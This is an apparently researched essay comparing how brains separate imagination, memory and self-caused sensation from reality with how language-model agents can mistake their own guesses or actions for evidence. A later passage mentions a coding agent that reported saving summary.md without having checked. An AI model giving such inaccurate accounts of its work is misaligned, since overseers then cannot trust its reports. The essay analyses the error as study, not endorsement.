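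People's confidence shifted along with their answers, as if the image had been real evidence. Someone who could sense that their image was misleading them should have felt less sure of the answers it affected. When the researchers asked at the end, participants showed some awareness that imagining had affected their answers, but this general awareness was unrelated to how well they adjusted their confidence for the effect on individual trials.

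### Expecting a sound that doesn't come

Expecting a grating involves believing it will be there, while imagining one doesn't, and the two seem to have separate effects. In three experiments reported in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) found that imagining a grating made people more likely to report it, whether or not they expected it to appear.

Relying on expectation is often sensible. If the doorbell has always rung after the sound of a car in the drive, a faint ring after a car arrives is probably the doorbell. But expectation can mislead people when it persists after the pattern has ended, or when they rely on it so heavily that they hear the bell when there is no sound.

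In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) used a method from the 1940s to study what people hear when they expect a tone. Participants listened for a tone in noise while a checkerboard flashed on a screen. At first, a barely audible tone usually came with the checkerboard, so people learned to expect it. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the tone became fainter or was missing more and more often. Reporting a tone when there was none counted as a conditioned hallucination.

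The 59 participants formed four groups, based on whether they heard voices daily and whether they had a diagnosed psychotic illness. The voice-hearers without a diagnosis explained their voices in metaphysical terms. Some people in every group reported tones that weren't there, but voice-hearers, with or without a diagnosis, did so more often and with more confidence. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would normally detect it a quarter of the time.

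To explain this, the researchers fitted a model in which people combine what they hear with a prior, which is what they believed before hearing it. The parameter ν (nu) sets how much the prior counts. A simple way to write the idea is

p = (ν × prior + evidence) / (ν + 1)

where p is how probable the tone seems, and the prior and the evidence both run from 0 to 1. At ν = 1 they count equally, and above 1 the prior counts for more.

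Suppose the checkerboard has led two people to expect a tone with a probability of 0.8, and their ears provide almost no evidence of one, say 0.1. For the first person, with ν = 1, p is 0.45. For the second, with ν = 3, p is about 0.63, so the second person is more likely to report a tone. If the tone is loud and the evidence is 1, p is 0.90 for the first person and 0.85 for the second, a difference that hardly matters. This fits the finding that the groups differed only on silent or nearly silent trials. Expectation can also hide a real sound. With a prior of 0.1 and evidence of 1, p is 0.55 at ν = 1 but only about 0.33 at ν = 3. In the mixing model, by contrast, a matching image can only make people more likely to say "real".

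The fitted values of ν were higher in voice-hearers, again regardless of diagnosis. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was changing.

Brain areas that respond to tones were more active during conditioned hallucinations, when people reported tones that weren't played, than when they correctly reported silence. Powers and colleagues take this as a sign that people really heard the tones and didn't just say so. But if imagining and perceiving use the same brain areas, activity there can't show which one occurred. The confidence ratings are better evidence, since people who were only guessing should have been unsure.

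The role of strong priors is also in dispute. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018) describes evidence for nearly the opposite view, in which people hear voices because their brains fail to discount their own inner speech. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (2025) tested whether strong priors could take the form of slow learning, in which people cling to old expectations. Models with slow learning failed the study's tests. Patients who hallucinate also report too many signals in tasks where the chance of a signal never changes, so they have no outdated pattern to cling to. They may arrive at the laboratory with a bias towards hearing things, but normal learning would remove that bias during the task, and the data don't show this happening.

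### Learning what reality looks like

Someone in a bathroom with patterned wallpaper can be certain that the pattern continues behind their head, but they don't see it there. They do seem to see it at the edge of their view, where their eyes pick up very little detail. Gershman uses this example, borrowed from Ramachandran and Hirstein, to argue that seeing something is different from believing strongly that it is there. The strength of an expectation therefore doesn't by itself explain why it sometimes feels like perception.

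Gershman builds on the comparison with machine learning. In his account, the visual system is the generator, the brain trains a discriminator to detect the generator's imitations, and people feel they are seeing whatever the discriminator accepts as real. For example, they seem to see the wallpaper at the edge of their view because the brain simulates it convincingly. He places the discriminator in the same frontal region that researchers have linked to judging the source of memories.

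If real and generated states are equally common, the best possible discriminator gives a state s this probability of being real:

R(s) / (R(s) + G(s))

R(s) is how often state s occurs among real states, and G(s) is how often it occurs among generated ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real states and 19 in 1,000 generated ones contain a vivid object that changes colour whenever the person wants it to. The discriminator gives such an object a 5 per cent chance of being real. A threshold based only on strength would classify it as real because it is vivid.

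A fixed threshold always applies the same test to one quantity, whereas a discriminator learns which features separate the two kinds of state and can learn again if the generator improves. Learning the features would help with an old objection to using vividness as the test of reality, an idea that goes back to David Hume. Reeves points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects, and can summon images and move them around but can't do this with reality, and therefore defines "strength" to include plausibility and lack of control as well as vividness. This definition keeps the threshold rule but leaves unexplained how the brain combines these cues into one number, which a discriminator would have to learn.

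Control isn't enough on its own either, because people rarely mistake even unbidden images for real objects. Dijkstra and Fleming take this as a reason to think the brain relies on the strength of an image, since unbidden images are usually weak too. A discriminator could use both cues, much like the flexible judgement Dijkstra and colleagues argue for in their analysis of why brains need reality monitoring.

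It is hard to see how the brain could train the discriminator in Gershman's proposal. A discriminator learns from examples labeled as real or generated. In machine learning, the software supplies the labels because it keeps track of which examples the generator made. The brain would need its own record of which states it had generated, and if that record were reliable, it would hardly need a discriminator. Perhaps the brain has such a record only for deliberate images, and applies what it learns from them to images that arise unbidden. Gershman leaves open how neurons could learn this way, and the proposal has no experiment comparable to the one-trial test of the threshold.

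### From a faint grating to a hallucination

Judging whether a barely visible grating in static is real differs greatly from judging whether a voice that comments on one's day is real. In the laboratory, people judge a simple pattern that they have just been told to imagine, with little other information. In everyday life, they can also check one sense against another and consider whether what they perceive is plausible. Thomas Pace, a neuroscientist who commented on the 2025 study for Live Science, notes that it left out these cues. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly still probably won't think it is real, because they know that pink elephants don't exist. Her team is now testing how such context affects the judgement.

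The conditioned tones are just as simple, but they are linked more directly to everyday hallucinations. People who reported more of these tones also had more severe hallucinations outside the laboratory. A general readiness to report sounds could raise both scores, so this doesn't show that the same process produces both.

A single threshold also doesn't separate how real something looks from whether the person believes it is real. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate after losing some of their sight, generally know that what they see isn't there. Lucid dreamers know they are dreaming, although the dream still feels real. Some of Perky's participants may have been in a similar position, because they had no explanation other than imagination for what they saw. According to Dijkstra and Fleming, one of the remarks Perky recorded was "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would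 have thought it real".

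## What do confabulating patients show about the check that fails?

People can also be wrong about what is real without hallucinating. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain can see the hospital around them but act on memories and plans that no longer apply.

*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman who had a brain haemorrhage when a weakened artery burst. Weeks later, in a rehabilitation unit in Bern, she got up one morning, packed her suitcase and went to say goodbye to a nurse. She said she had to look after her little boy, who hadn't eaten yet, but her children were all adults. She also walked into another patient's room, saying it was her living room, and left a test session to watch her children play on the terrace. She regularly got upset when staff told her that her children had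 grown up.

Her memory for new events was very poor. When the researchers asked her to recall a list of words, she was usually astonished to hear that she had learned one, but she never produced a word that wasn't on the list.

### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

A confabulation is provoked if a question or a memory test draws it out. Spontaneous confabulation is harder to establish, so Schnider and colleagues counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a false belief. A patient who claimed to be giving a speech in parliament would qualify only if they also acted on that belief, for example by packing a suitcase for the trip.

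Six of the 16 patients with amnesia confabulated spontaneously, but they produced no more false words in the list test than the others. This suggests that spontaneous confabulation is not just a severe form of the provoked kind, because if it were, these six should have produced the most. Another patient, a 42-year-old woman who had been in a road accident, produced 37 false words, while healthy people average about one. Yet she knew where she was, and she never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief.

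Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, divided confabulation further in a study of 29 patients. They separated false words in memory tests from "momentary" confabulations, which are false answers to questions about things like the patient's own past, and from "fantastic" confabulations, which defy common sense. One man said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy.

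A common explanation of confabulation is that patients make things up to fill gaps in their memory. Schnider and colleagues tested this with 15 questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2 of them on average, other patients 1.1 and healthy people 0.8. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only five spontaneous confabulators, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Two of the five answered none of the questions. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* likewise reports that confabulating patients don't invent answers to questions such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?"

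Gap-filling may still explain some momentary confabulations. In Nahum and colleagues' study, patients who explained more of the non-existent things also gave more false answers to the other questions (a correlation of 0.69). Slowness at switching between two tasks predicted those false answers even better. Momentary confabulation probably has several causes.

### The second run of a memory test

Schnider and colleagues separated the spontaneous confabulators from the other patients with a recognition test. Patients saw 120 line drawings, one at a time, and said whether they had already seen each one in that run. Forty were repeats. An hour later they took the test again with the same drawings, but different ones recurred. The researchers told them to forget the first run and report only repeats within the second.

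In the first run, a drawing that looks familiar is almost certainly a repeat. In the second, every drawing looks familiar, so the patient has to judge whether the familiarity comes from this run or the earlier one. The researchers measured the failure to do so as

(false positives₂ / hits₂) − (false positives₁ / hits₁)

where a hit is a repeat that the patient reports, a false positive is a first showing that the patient calls a repeat, and the numbers mark the run.

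Two invented patients, Dora and Emil, each have 32 hits and 4 false positives in the first run. In the second, Dora has 28 hits and 7 false positives, so her score is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. Emil has 32 hits and 24 false positives, so his is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. Dora is forgetting more, but Emil is treating an hour-old memory as if it belonged to the current run. His extra errors show that he stored the drawings, because a patient who had completely forgotten the first run would find the second no harder.

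All five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy person. The other patients with amnesia scored about the same as healthy people. Performance on the first run didn't separate the groups, so the spontaneous confabulators weren't simply worse at storing information.

In 1996 the researchers concluded that these patients couldn't recognise the order in which they had learned things. Schnider later narrowed the claim. To pass the second run, people need to know only whether their memory of a drawing belongs to the present, not when else they saw it.

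### Schnider's reality filter

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, attributes this judgement to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area on the underside of the frontal lobes. The proposed process has three steps:

1. Something brings a memory or thought to mind.
2. After 200 to 300 milliseconds, if the thought doesn't belong to the present, the orbitofrontal cortex sends a signal that briefly holds back synchronised activity across much of the cortex.
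3. At 400 to 600 milliseconds, the person recognises what the thought is about. The brain also stores it again, in a form that marks it as either real or only a thought.

The filter only marks thoughts that don't apply to the present, so any thought it fails to mark counts as current. If damage stops the marking, a patient treats the memory of a hungry child as being as current as the nurse in the doorway. The reality threshold for perception has the opposite default, since a weak signal counts as imagined unless something strengthens it.

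The timing comes from recordings of electrical activity on the scalps of healthy people. Most drawings evoked a negative wave over the front of the head at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but drawings on their first showing in the second run, the ones patients get wrong, did not. New and repeated drawings in the first run evoked different activity only at 400 to 600 milliseconds. The brain therefore seems to distinguish old memories from current ones before the person fully recognises them. Brain scans of healthy people doing repeated runs also showed activity in the area where patients' injuries overlap most.

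These results are better evidence of when the check happens than of how it works. The brain can respond differently to a drawing from the earlier run only if it already has some information that distinguishes the runs, and the account doesn't specify that information. One of the open questions Schnider lists is what qualifies a real-world memory as belonging to reality.

The third step also resembles the stored source label that Johnson and Raye argued against. Schnider supports this step by observing that confabulating patients may recall events as if they had lived through them when they have only talked about them. But this could also happen without a label, if those conversations left the patients with vivid images.

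Some of the best evidence for the filter comes from comparing the same patients before and after recovery. As they regained the ability to pass the second run, they stopped confabulating and became oriented again. However, most people with this kind of damage never have lasting confusion about reality, and nearly all who do eventually recover, so other parts of the brain may be able to take over. *What does extinction have to do with confabulation?* (Schnider, Nahum and Ptak, 2017) also limits the account to sudden, localised damage, which excludes similar confusion in degenerative dementia.

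### When an expected outcome doesn't occur

Another of Schnider's patients, a retired psychiatrist, believed she was working at the hospital where she was being treated. She repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her patients. They were never there, but this didn't change her mind.

Animals normally stop responding to a cue when the reward it used to predict no longer comes, which psychologists call extinction. Monkeys with damage to the same orbitofrontal area are bad at this, and the area contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider hypothesizes that the human brain uses the same neural signal to mark thoughts that don't apply to the present.

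Nahum and colleagues tested extinction by showing patients two faces and asking which one would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face for several trials. Then it failed to appear, which meant it had switched to the other face. On the next trial, spontaneous confabulators chose the old face 74 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for other patients.

This error rate, combined with delayed recall of a word list, correctly classified 93 per cent of the patients as spontaneous confabulators or not. The rule might do worse with new patients, because the researchers derived it from these same 28.

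Schnider states the account in words. The extinction part of it can take the form of a standard learning rule:

V ← V + α × (o − V)

Here V is how strongly someone expects an outcome, o is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the psychiatrist starts out certain that her patients are waiting (V = 1) and finds nobody there five times. With an α of 0.5, her expectation falls to about 3 per cent. With an α of 0.02, it is still about 90 per cent.

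A low α would also make it hard to learn new associations, but in an earlier version of the face task, spontaneous confabulators learned them as well as other patients with amnesia did. This suggests that only learning from absent outcomes is impaired. The 2012 results support this less clearly, because the spontaneous confabulators also abandoned the correct face somewhat more often while the disk was still on it.

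The rule is harder to apply to the line drawings, since no expected outcome fails to occur when a drawing appears for the first time in the second run. Both tasks might depend on the orbitofrontal cortex keeping track of which situation a person is in when the situations look the same. The two runs use the same drawings, and the same two faces appear before and after the disk switches. Someone who couldn't tell the situations apart would fail both tasks. Patients' scores on the two tasks were correlated (0.59), though Schnider's account also predicts this.

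### Faulty retrieval, poor monitoring or confused sources?

Morris Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and their colleagues explain confabulation as a failure of strategic retrieval, which means deliberately searching for a memory and evaluating what comes up. In their account, a faulty memory comes to mind and the patient fails to reject it. Their confabulating patients added wrong details to fairy tales and Bible stories as well as to their own past. A failure to filter out memories that don't belong to the present can't explain the errors in the stories, because getting a fairy tale right doesn't depend on what is happening now.

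Schnider replies that these are different checks. Recognising that a picture only resembles an earlier one also affects brain activity at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but with the opposite electrical polarity. Some patients fail both kinds of test, and both failures may contribute to what they say. Schnider also acknowledges that the test with line drawings may predict confabulation poorly when researchers select patients by the cause of their brain damage instead of matching them for the severity of their amnesia. This was one difference between the two teams' studies.

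A formal model of memory shows why retrieval needs a check. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* uses ACT-R, a long-established computer model of the mind, and links confabulation to damage in an area that controls effortful retrieval. In ACT-R, the basic activation of a memory is

B = ln(Σ tⱼ^−d)

where tⱼ is the time since the person used the memory for the j-th time and d is usually 0.5. Suppose a patient went to work 2,000 times about ten years ago, or 3,650 days. The activation of that routine is ln(2,000 / √3,650), or about 3.5. If a nurse told the patient six hours ago that they were in hospital, the activation of that memory is ln(1 / √0.25), or about 0.7. The old routine comes to mind more easily, even in a healthy person, so something else has to keep it from guiding what they do. That fits the finding that most of the beliefs these patients act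 on come from real experiences, usually habits.

On the source-monitoring account, patients might confabulate because they misjudge where their memories came from. Marcia Johnson, Margaret O'Connor and Joel Cantor tested this in 1997. Nahum and colleagues report that the confabulating patient in that study did no worse on source-memory tasks than patients who didn't confabulate. Schnider argues that such tasks require conscious effort, whereas the filter acts before people are aware of a memory.

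*Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring* (Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice, 2010) reports a different result with three spontaneous confabulators. The patients failed the second run of Schnider's recognition test, as expected. But older memories didn't intrude into the present in a task about when the patients had learned things. The patients also tended to remember imagined events as real, while patients with similar aneurysms who didn't confabulate did not make this error.

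Turner and colleagues concluded that confabulating patients have a general problem with source monitoring. The patients' errors about imagined events rule out a problem with time alone. These errors are weaker evidence against Schnider's later account, which predicts them because it holds that patients store their own thoughts as if they referred to reality. The task about time is stronger evidence against that account, unless the task's demand for deliberate judgement explains the result. The disagreement remains open because one study had three patients and the other had one.

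### Explaining a choice one didn't make

People also invent explanations for their own behaviour. In a case that Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in 1978, surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. The patient picked matching pictures, a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The left half hadn't seen the snow. When the researchers asked about the choices, the patient said that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

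Healthy people do something similar. In an experiment Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. Even after the experiment, 70 per cent of the swaps remained undetected, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

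Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, so they couldn't have chosen for those reasons. Others mentioned features that weren't in the photograph they were holding, and may have been remembering why they chose the original. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that reasons for swapped and genuine choices didn't differ significantly in how certain, specific or emotional they were. People may partly construct their reasons even for choices they really made, although these measures could be too crude to detect a difference.

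Forgetting the original face isn't enough to explain the effect, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they detect some swaps without saying so. If so, the 13 per cent figure understates how often people detect the swap, and their explanations don't use everything they detected. Accepting the wrong face can also change which face people prefer afterwards, so an invented reason may later become a real one.

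### Generating, checking and explaining

It helps to separate producing content, checking whether it applies and explaining what one has done. The woman who added 37 false words to the list never acted on a false belief. The woman with the suitcase added no false words, but treated an old duty as a current one. The separation isn't perfect, since many patients have several problems at once. The man who told the spy story also failed both filter tests, although he didn't clearly act on the story.

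An explanation can be wrong even when the facts it uses are right. The split-brain patient was right that there was a chicken and a shovel, but wrong about why the shovel had seemed to fit. The woman with the suitcase may have given her real reason for leaving, but that reason was a false belief about her son. Checking their facts against the world would have exposed her mistake but not the split-brain patient's.

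People often call any fluent falsehood from a language model a "confabulation", but the word fits many of these falsehoods poorly. It suggests that the model is filling a gap, and tests on patients who confabulate spontaneously did not support that explanation for their confabulations. The beliefs those patients act on mostly come from their own past, whereas a model that invents a reference may be combining patterns from text about other people's work.

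The term fits an invented explanation better. Someone can put a language model in the position of Johansson's participants by altering one of its earlier replies and asking why it wrote the altered version. The coding agent that reported saving summary.md partly resembles the spontaneous confabulators, because it treated a plan it had really made as a fact about the present. But the agent had never looked in the folder, while the psychiatrist kept looking for her patients and not finding them. To make her mistake, the agent would have to read a folder listing that lacks summary.md and go on working as if the file were there.

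## Why must an agent treat its own actions differently from evidence?

When people look from one side of a room to the other, the image on their retinas sweeps sideways, but the room seems to stay still. The image alone doesn't show whether the room or the eye moved. An animal that relied on its senses alone would keep reacting to its own movements.

### Subtracting the expected sensation

Flies turn to follow moving surroundings, which keeps their view steady. When a fly turns left of its own accord, it sees its surroundings slide to the right, yet it doesn't turn back. In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt published an experiment suggesting that the reflex stays on during voluntary movement. They turned a fly's head upside down and fixed it there with wax, which reversed the direction in which the fly saw its surroundings move. Once the fly started to move in either direction,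 it kept circling (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020, *A History of Corollary Discharge*). If movement switched off the reflex, the reversal shouldn't have mattered.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command, which they called an efference copy. The brain uses it to subtract the sensation that the movement should cause:

sensation attributed to the world = actual sensation − predicted sensation

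When the fly turns left at 10 degrees per second, its surroundings seem to move right at the same speed, written here as +10. The prediction is also +10, so the difference is zero. With the fly's head upside down, the surroundings seem to move at −10 while the prediction is still +10, so the difference is −10 − 10 = −20. The fly reacts as if its surroundings were moving left at twice its own speed. It turns further left to follow them and keeps circling. In the dark it moved fairly normally, according to *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, so the operation hadn't simply damaged its ability to move.

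In the same year, Roger Sperry independently reported similar circling in a fish after rotating one of its eyes and covering the other. The circling stopped when Sperry removed the part of the brain that received input from the rotated eye, but not when he removed the balance organs or several other brain regions. Sperry's term, "corollary discharge", now covers any motor-related signal that affects the senses, including signals that only dampen them during movement.

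The mechanism that compares predicted with actual sensation is called a comparator. In speech, its predictions seem quite specific. Whitford and Ford (2026) report in *A primer on corollary discharges* that the brain's hearing areas respond less to a person's own "ah" than to a recording of it or to a version that equipment distorts as the person speaks. Researchers still disagree about the exact circuit.

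The prediction also has to match when the sensation occurs. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* (Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson, 2019), 30 people moved one robot with their right hand while a second robot copied the movement and stroked their left forearm. They felt one touch without added delay and one 150 milliseconds late, then said which was more ticklish. On average, they chose the delayed touch 73 per cent of the time. After repeated exposure to the delay, this fell to 65 per cent, which suggests that their brains had begun to expect the touch later. The drop was only just statistically significant, but a related experiment on how strong taps felt showed larger changes the longer people had experienced a delay.

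A comparator infers what caused a sensation from how well the sensation matches a prediction, so it can mistake self-caused sensations for external ones, and vice versa. Even a delay of 100 milliseconds can make people attribute their own touch to something else.

### Are voices unpredicted inner speech?

A failed prediction might explain why some people with schizophrenia hear voices. In 1978 Irwin Feinberg suggested that a fault in corollary discharge could make it harder to distinguish self from world. When applied to voices, this idea treats inner speech as an action, which the brain normally predicts, dampening the response in its hearing areas. If the prediction fails, the person's own inner speech seems to come from someone else. A rival explanation is that overly strong expectations cause the voices.

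Some physical evidence supports treating silent speech as an action. *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis* describes studies that detected muscle activity during inner speech, and similar activity while patients heard voices.

Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, tested the idea by measuring how inner speech changes the brain's response to a real sound. They compared 55 patients who currently heard voices, 44 patients who didn't and 43 healthy people. Participants silently said "ba" or "bi" at a moment shown by a moving line on a screen, and at the same moment heard one of the two syllables through headphones. In other trials they only listened. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the N1, a brain wave that peaks about a tenth of a second after a sound and is larger for louder sounds.

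In healthy people, the N1 was smaller when the inner syllable matched the one they heard than when they only listened. In patients who heard voices, it was larger. This is some of the best evidence for the account, but a missing prediction should leave the response unchanged, so the account needs something more to explain the increase. The researchers also expected patients without current voices to respond normally, but these patients' N1 shrank when the syllables differed and not when they matched. Across all the patients, more severe voices correlated weakly with less suppression (−0.22).

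Studies of audible sounds show a difference of degree. In *Corollary discharge and efference copy mechanisms in schizophrenia and controls*, Liermann-Koch, Thielen and colleagues (2025) had 27 patients and 30 healthy people press a button to produce a tone. At one electrode, the N1 was smaller for self-made tones than for played-back ones, by 1.4 microvolts in patients and 4.1 in healthy people. In *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations*, Sonnelid, Boden and colleagues (2026) compared 14 patients who heard voices with 15 healthy people as they spoke aloud. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they suppressed the response to their own speech, but patients with more severe voices suppressed it less (a correlation of −0.54). Some earlier studies had found no link with severity.

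Critics have questioned each step of the account. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* argued that earlier experiments hadn't shown that the brain normally dampens inner speech. The 2025 study partly answers this, because healthy people showed the effect only for matching syllables. *Neurocognitive bases of self-monitoring of inner speech in hallucination prone individuals* suggests that people prone to hallucinations can make the comparison but don't always do so. Cho and Wu (2014), in *Is Inner Speech the Basis of Auditory Verbal Hallucination in Schizophrenia?*, favour an explanation based on spontaneous brain activity, which would involve no failed prediction because the voice wouldn't start as inner speech. But they allow that different kinds of voices may need different explanations.

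### The prize or the frog

An efference copy helps an animal work out which sensations it caused. An agent also has to decide what to infer about the world from its own choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model that learns by watching an expert can get this wrong.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Every recording therefore shows either "box 1, prize" or "box 2, prize".

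Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box someone opens and o what they find. P(θ ∣ a) means the probability of θ given a. For the expert, P(a ∣ θ) is 1 if a = θ and 0 if not. When the model sees the expert choose box 1, it can infer

P(θ = 1 ∣ a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

and correctly predict a prize.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box with a probability of one half. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, the same formula gives a probability of 1 that box 1 contains the prize. If it had picked box 2, the formula would have given the same probability for box 2. But the box it picks will contain a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion.

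The formula fails because the expert's choice depended on θ, while the model's did not. The model's choice is an intervention, which statisticians write as do(a). Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain the difference in *Causal Machine Learning* with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone can learn about the season by seeing the sprinkler running, but not by turning it on, though the pavement gets slippery either way.

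In the same way, choosing box 1 tells the model nothing about where the prize is, so P(θ = 1 ∣ do(a = 1)) stays at ½. Its chance of winning is

P(prize ∣ do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

where the first product is for a prize in box 1 and the second for a prize in box 2.

Once the model opens the box, it can update its belief about θ using what it finds. The two ways of doing so are:

| Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
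|---|---|
| P(θ ∣ a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a ∣ θ) × P(o ∣ θ, a) | P(θ ∣ do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o ∣ θ, a) |

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the total for both boxes gives the probability. The term P(a ∣ θ) drops out. It is the probability that the expert would have made this choice if the prize were in box θ.

Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. The formula on the right gives ½ × 0 for box 1 and ½ × 1 for box 2, so the prize must be in box 2. The formula on the left gives ½ × 1 × 0 for box 1 and ½ × 0 × 1 for box 2. Both are zero because the frog rules out box 1 and the formula treats the model's own choice as ruling out box 2, so neither box can hold the prize.

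Ortega and colleagues compare interventions to efference copies, which let the brain discount sensations caused by its own actions. But the model in the box game must give full weight to what its action reveals, and discount only the inference from the action back to a cause.

### When the expert sometimes makes mistakes

If the expert is fallible, the model still has possible explanations for what it observes, but it can persist with one despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines, where the best one paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert played the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

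Suppose the model plays machine 3 and treats this as the expert's choice. The odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any one of the others, rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds should fall by a factor of 3, because the best machine fails 25 per cent of the time and the others 75 per cent. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best even though it has just failed.

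When the model treated its past choices as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. When it treated its past choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs can only illustrate the pattern, but the calculation explains it.

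The same error can occur in text. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in its context, the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and build on it, because people who named an author in its training text often knew who it was.

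### When the error disappears

A larger model or more recordings of the expert wouldn't fix the error. In the box game, the model already predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing θ. The error occurs because θ is a hidden confounder, a variable the model can't see that affects both the expert's choice and the outcome.

Without a hidden confounder, both formulas give the same answer. If the model could see where the prize was, its choice would add nothing to what it knew. The error also becomes small if other observations reveal enough about the task. For example, a user's messages might gradually make clear what the user wants. The error is most serious when observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more.

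However, an agent can't ignore all its choices. If the organisers put the prize in whichever box the agent chose, the choice would determine θ, and the agent would be right to feel certain about θ. An agent can only tell what an intervention changes if it knows what causes what.

### Learning to treat actions as interventions

Ortega and colleagues propose teaching the difference with two training signals. In factual teaching, the agent predicts an observation, and its penalty is −log P(o), where o is what it actually observes. In counterfactual teaching, the agent samples an action from its own probabilities. An expert who knows θ then reveals the action they would have taken, ā, and the agent's penalty is −log P(ā). This teaching is counterfactual because nobody carries out the expert's action, so only the agent's own action affects what happens next.

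In the box game, the agent now opens the wrong box half the time. Factual teaching therefore lowers its predicted chance of a prize from 1 to ½. In longer tasks, its past choices give no information about θ beyond what its observations already provide, so it learns to rely on the results of those choices. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model learns to treat its past actions as interventions if training fully succeeds.

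This method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the agent does, so recordings aren't enough. If the agent opens box 2 but the expert in the recording opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what the agent would have found. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 would be misleading, because the expert opened that box only when it held the prize. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

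Douglas and colleagues show that the agent doesn't need the expert if it can act, see what happens and retrain on the results. Because its choices don't depend on the hidden state, the new data contain the correct outcome frequencies. In the box game, half its choices lead to a frog. Nobody has to reveal the hidden state, as long as that state varies independently of what the agent does.

One test of this used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of the secret code were always the same and five changed from game to game. A small model first learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it expected the lock to open after it had flipped the last switches. It then trained on games it had played itself, with the failures marked.

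After the extra training, the gap between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance, measured by KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Being certain of success when the true chance is one in four gives a divergence of about 1.39. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so the training mainly corrected its expectations.

Retraining also helps with a related error about future actions. In a three-round card game, a player who plays three diamonds always wins, one who starts with a heart has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and anyone else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners start with a diamond, because most players who start with one make a mistake later. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would play the next two rounds perfectly after doing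 so. If it repeatedly retrains on its own wins, in theory this share rises to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths, and approaches 1.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that methods that train language models on their own outputs, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, may reduce both errors. But their experiments used small models and simple games. Ortega and colleagues also warn that a model will confirm its own delusions if its text goes back into its training data without feedback.

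### Knowing the source is not enough

A perfect record of who did what wouldn't have helped the model in the box game. It could have stored "I opened box 1" and still applied the formula for the expert's choices, because it had learned only that formula. Ortega and colleagues say that a symbol and its intervened version are best seen as different symbols. Three yes-or-no symbols can form 2³ = 8 histories, but if each symbol can be either an observation or the agent's own action, there are 4³ = 64, and the model has to learn what follows from each history.

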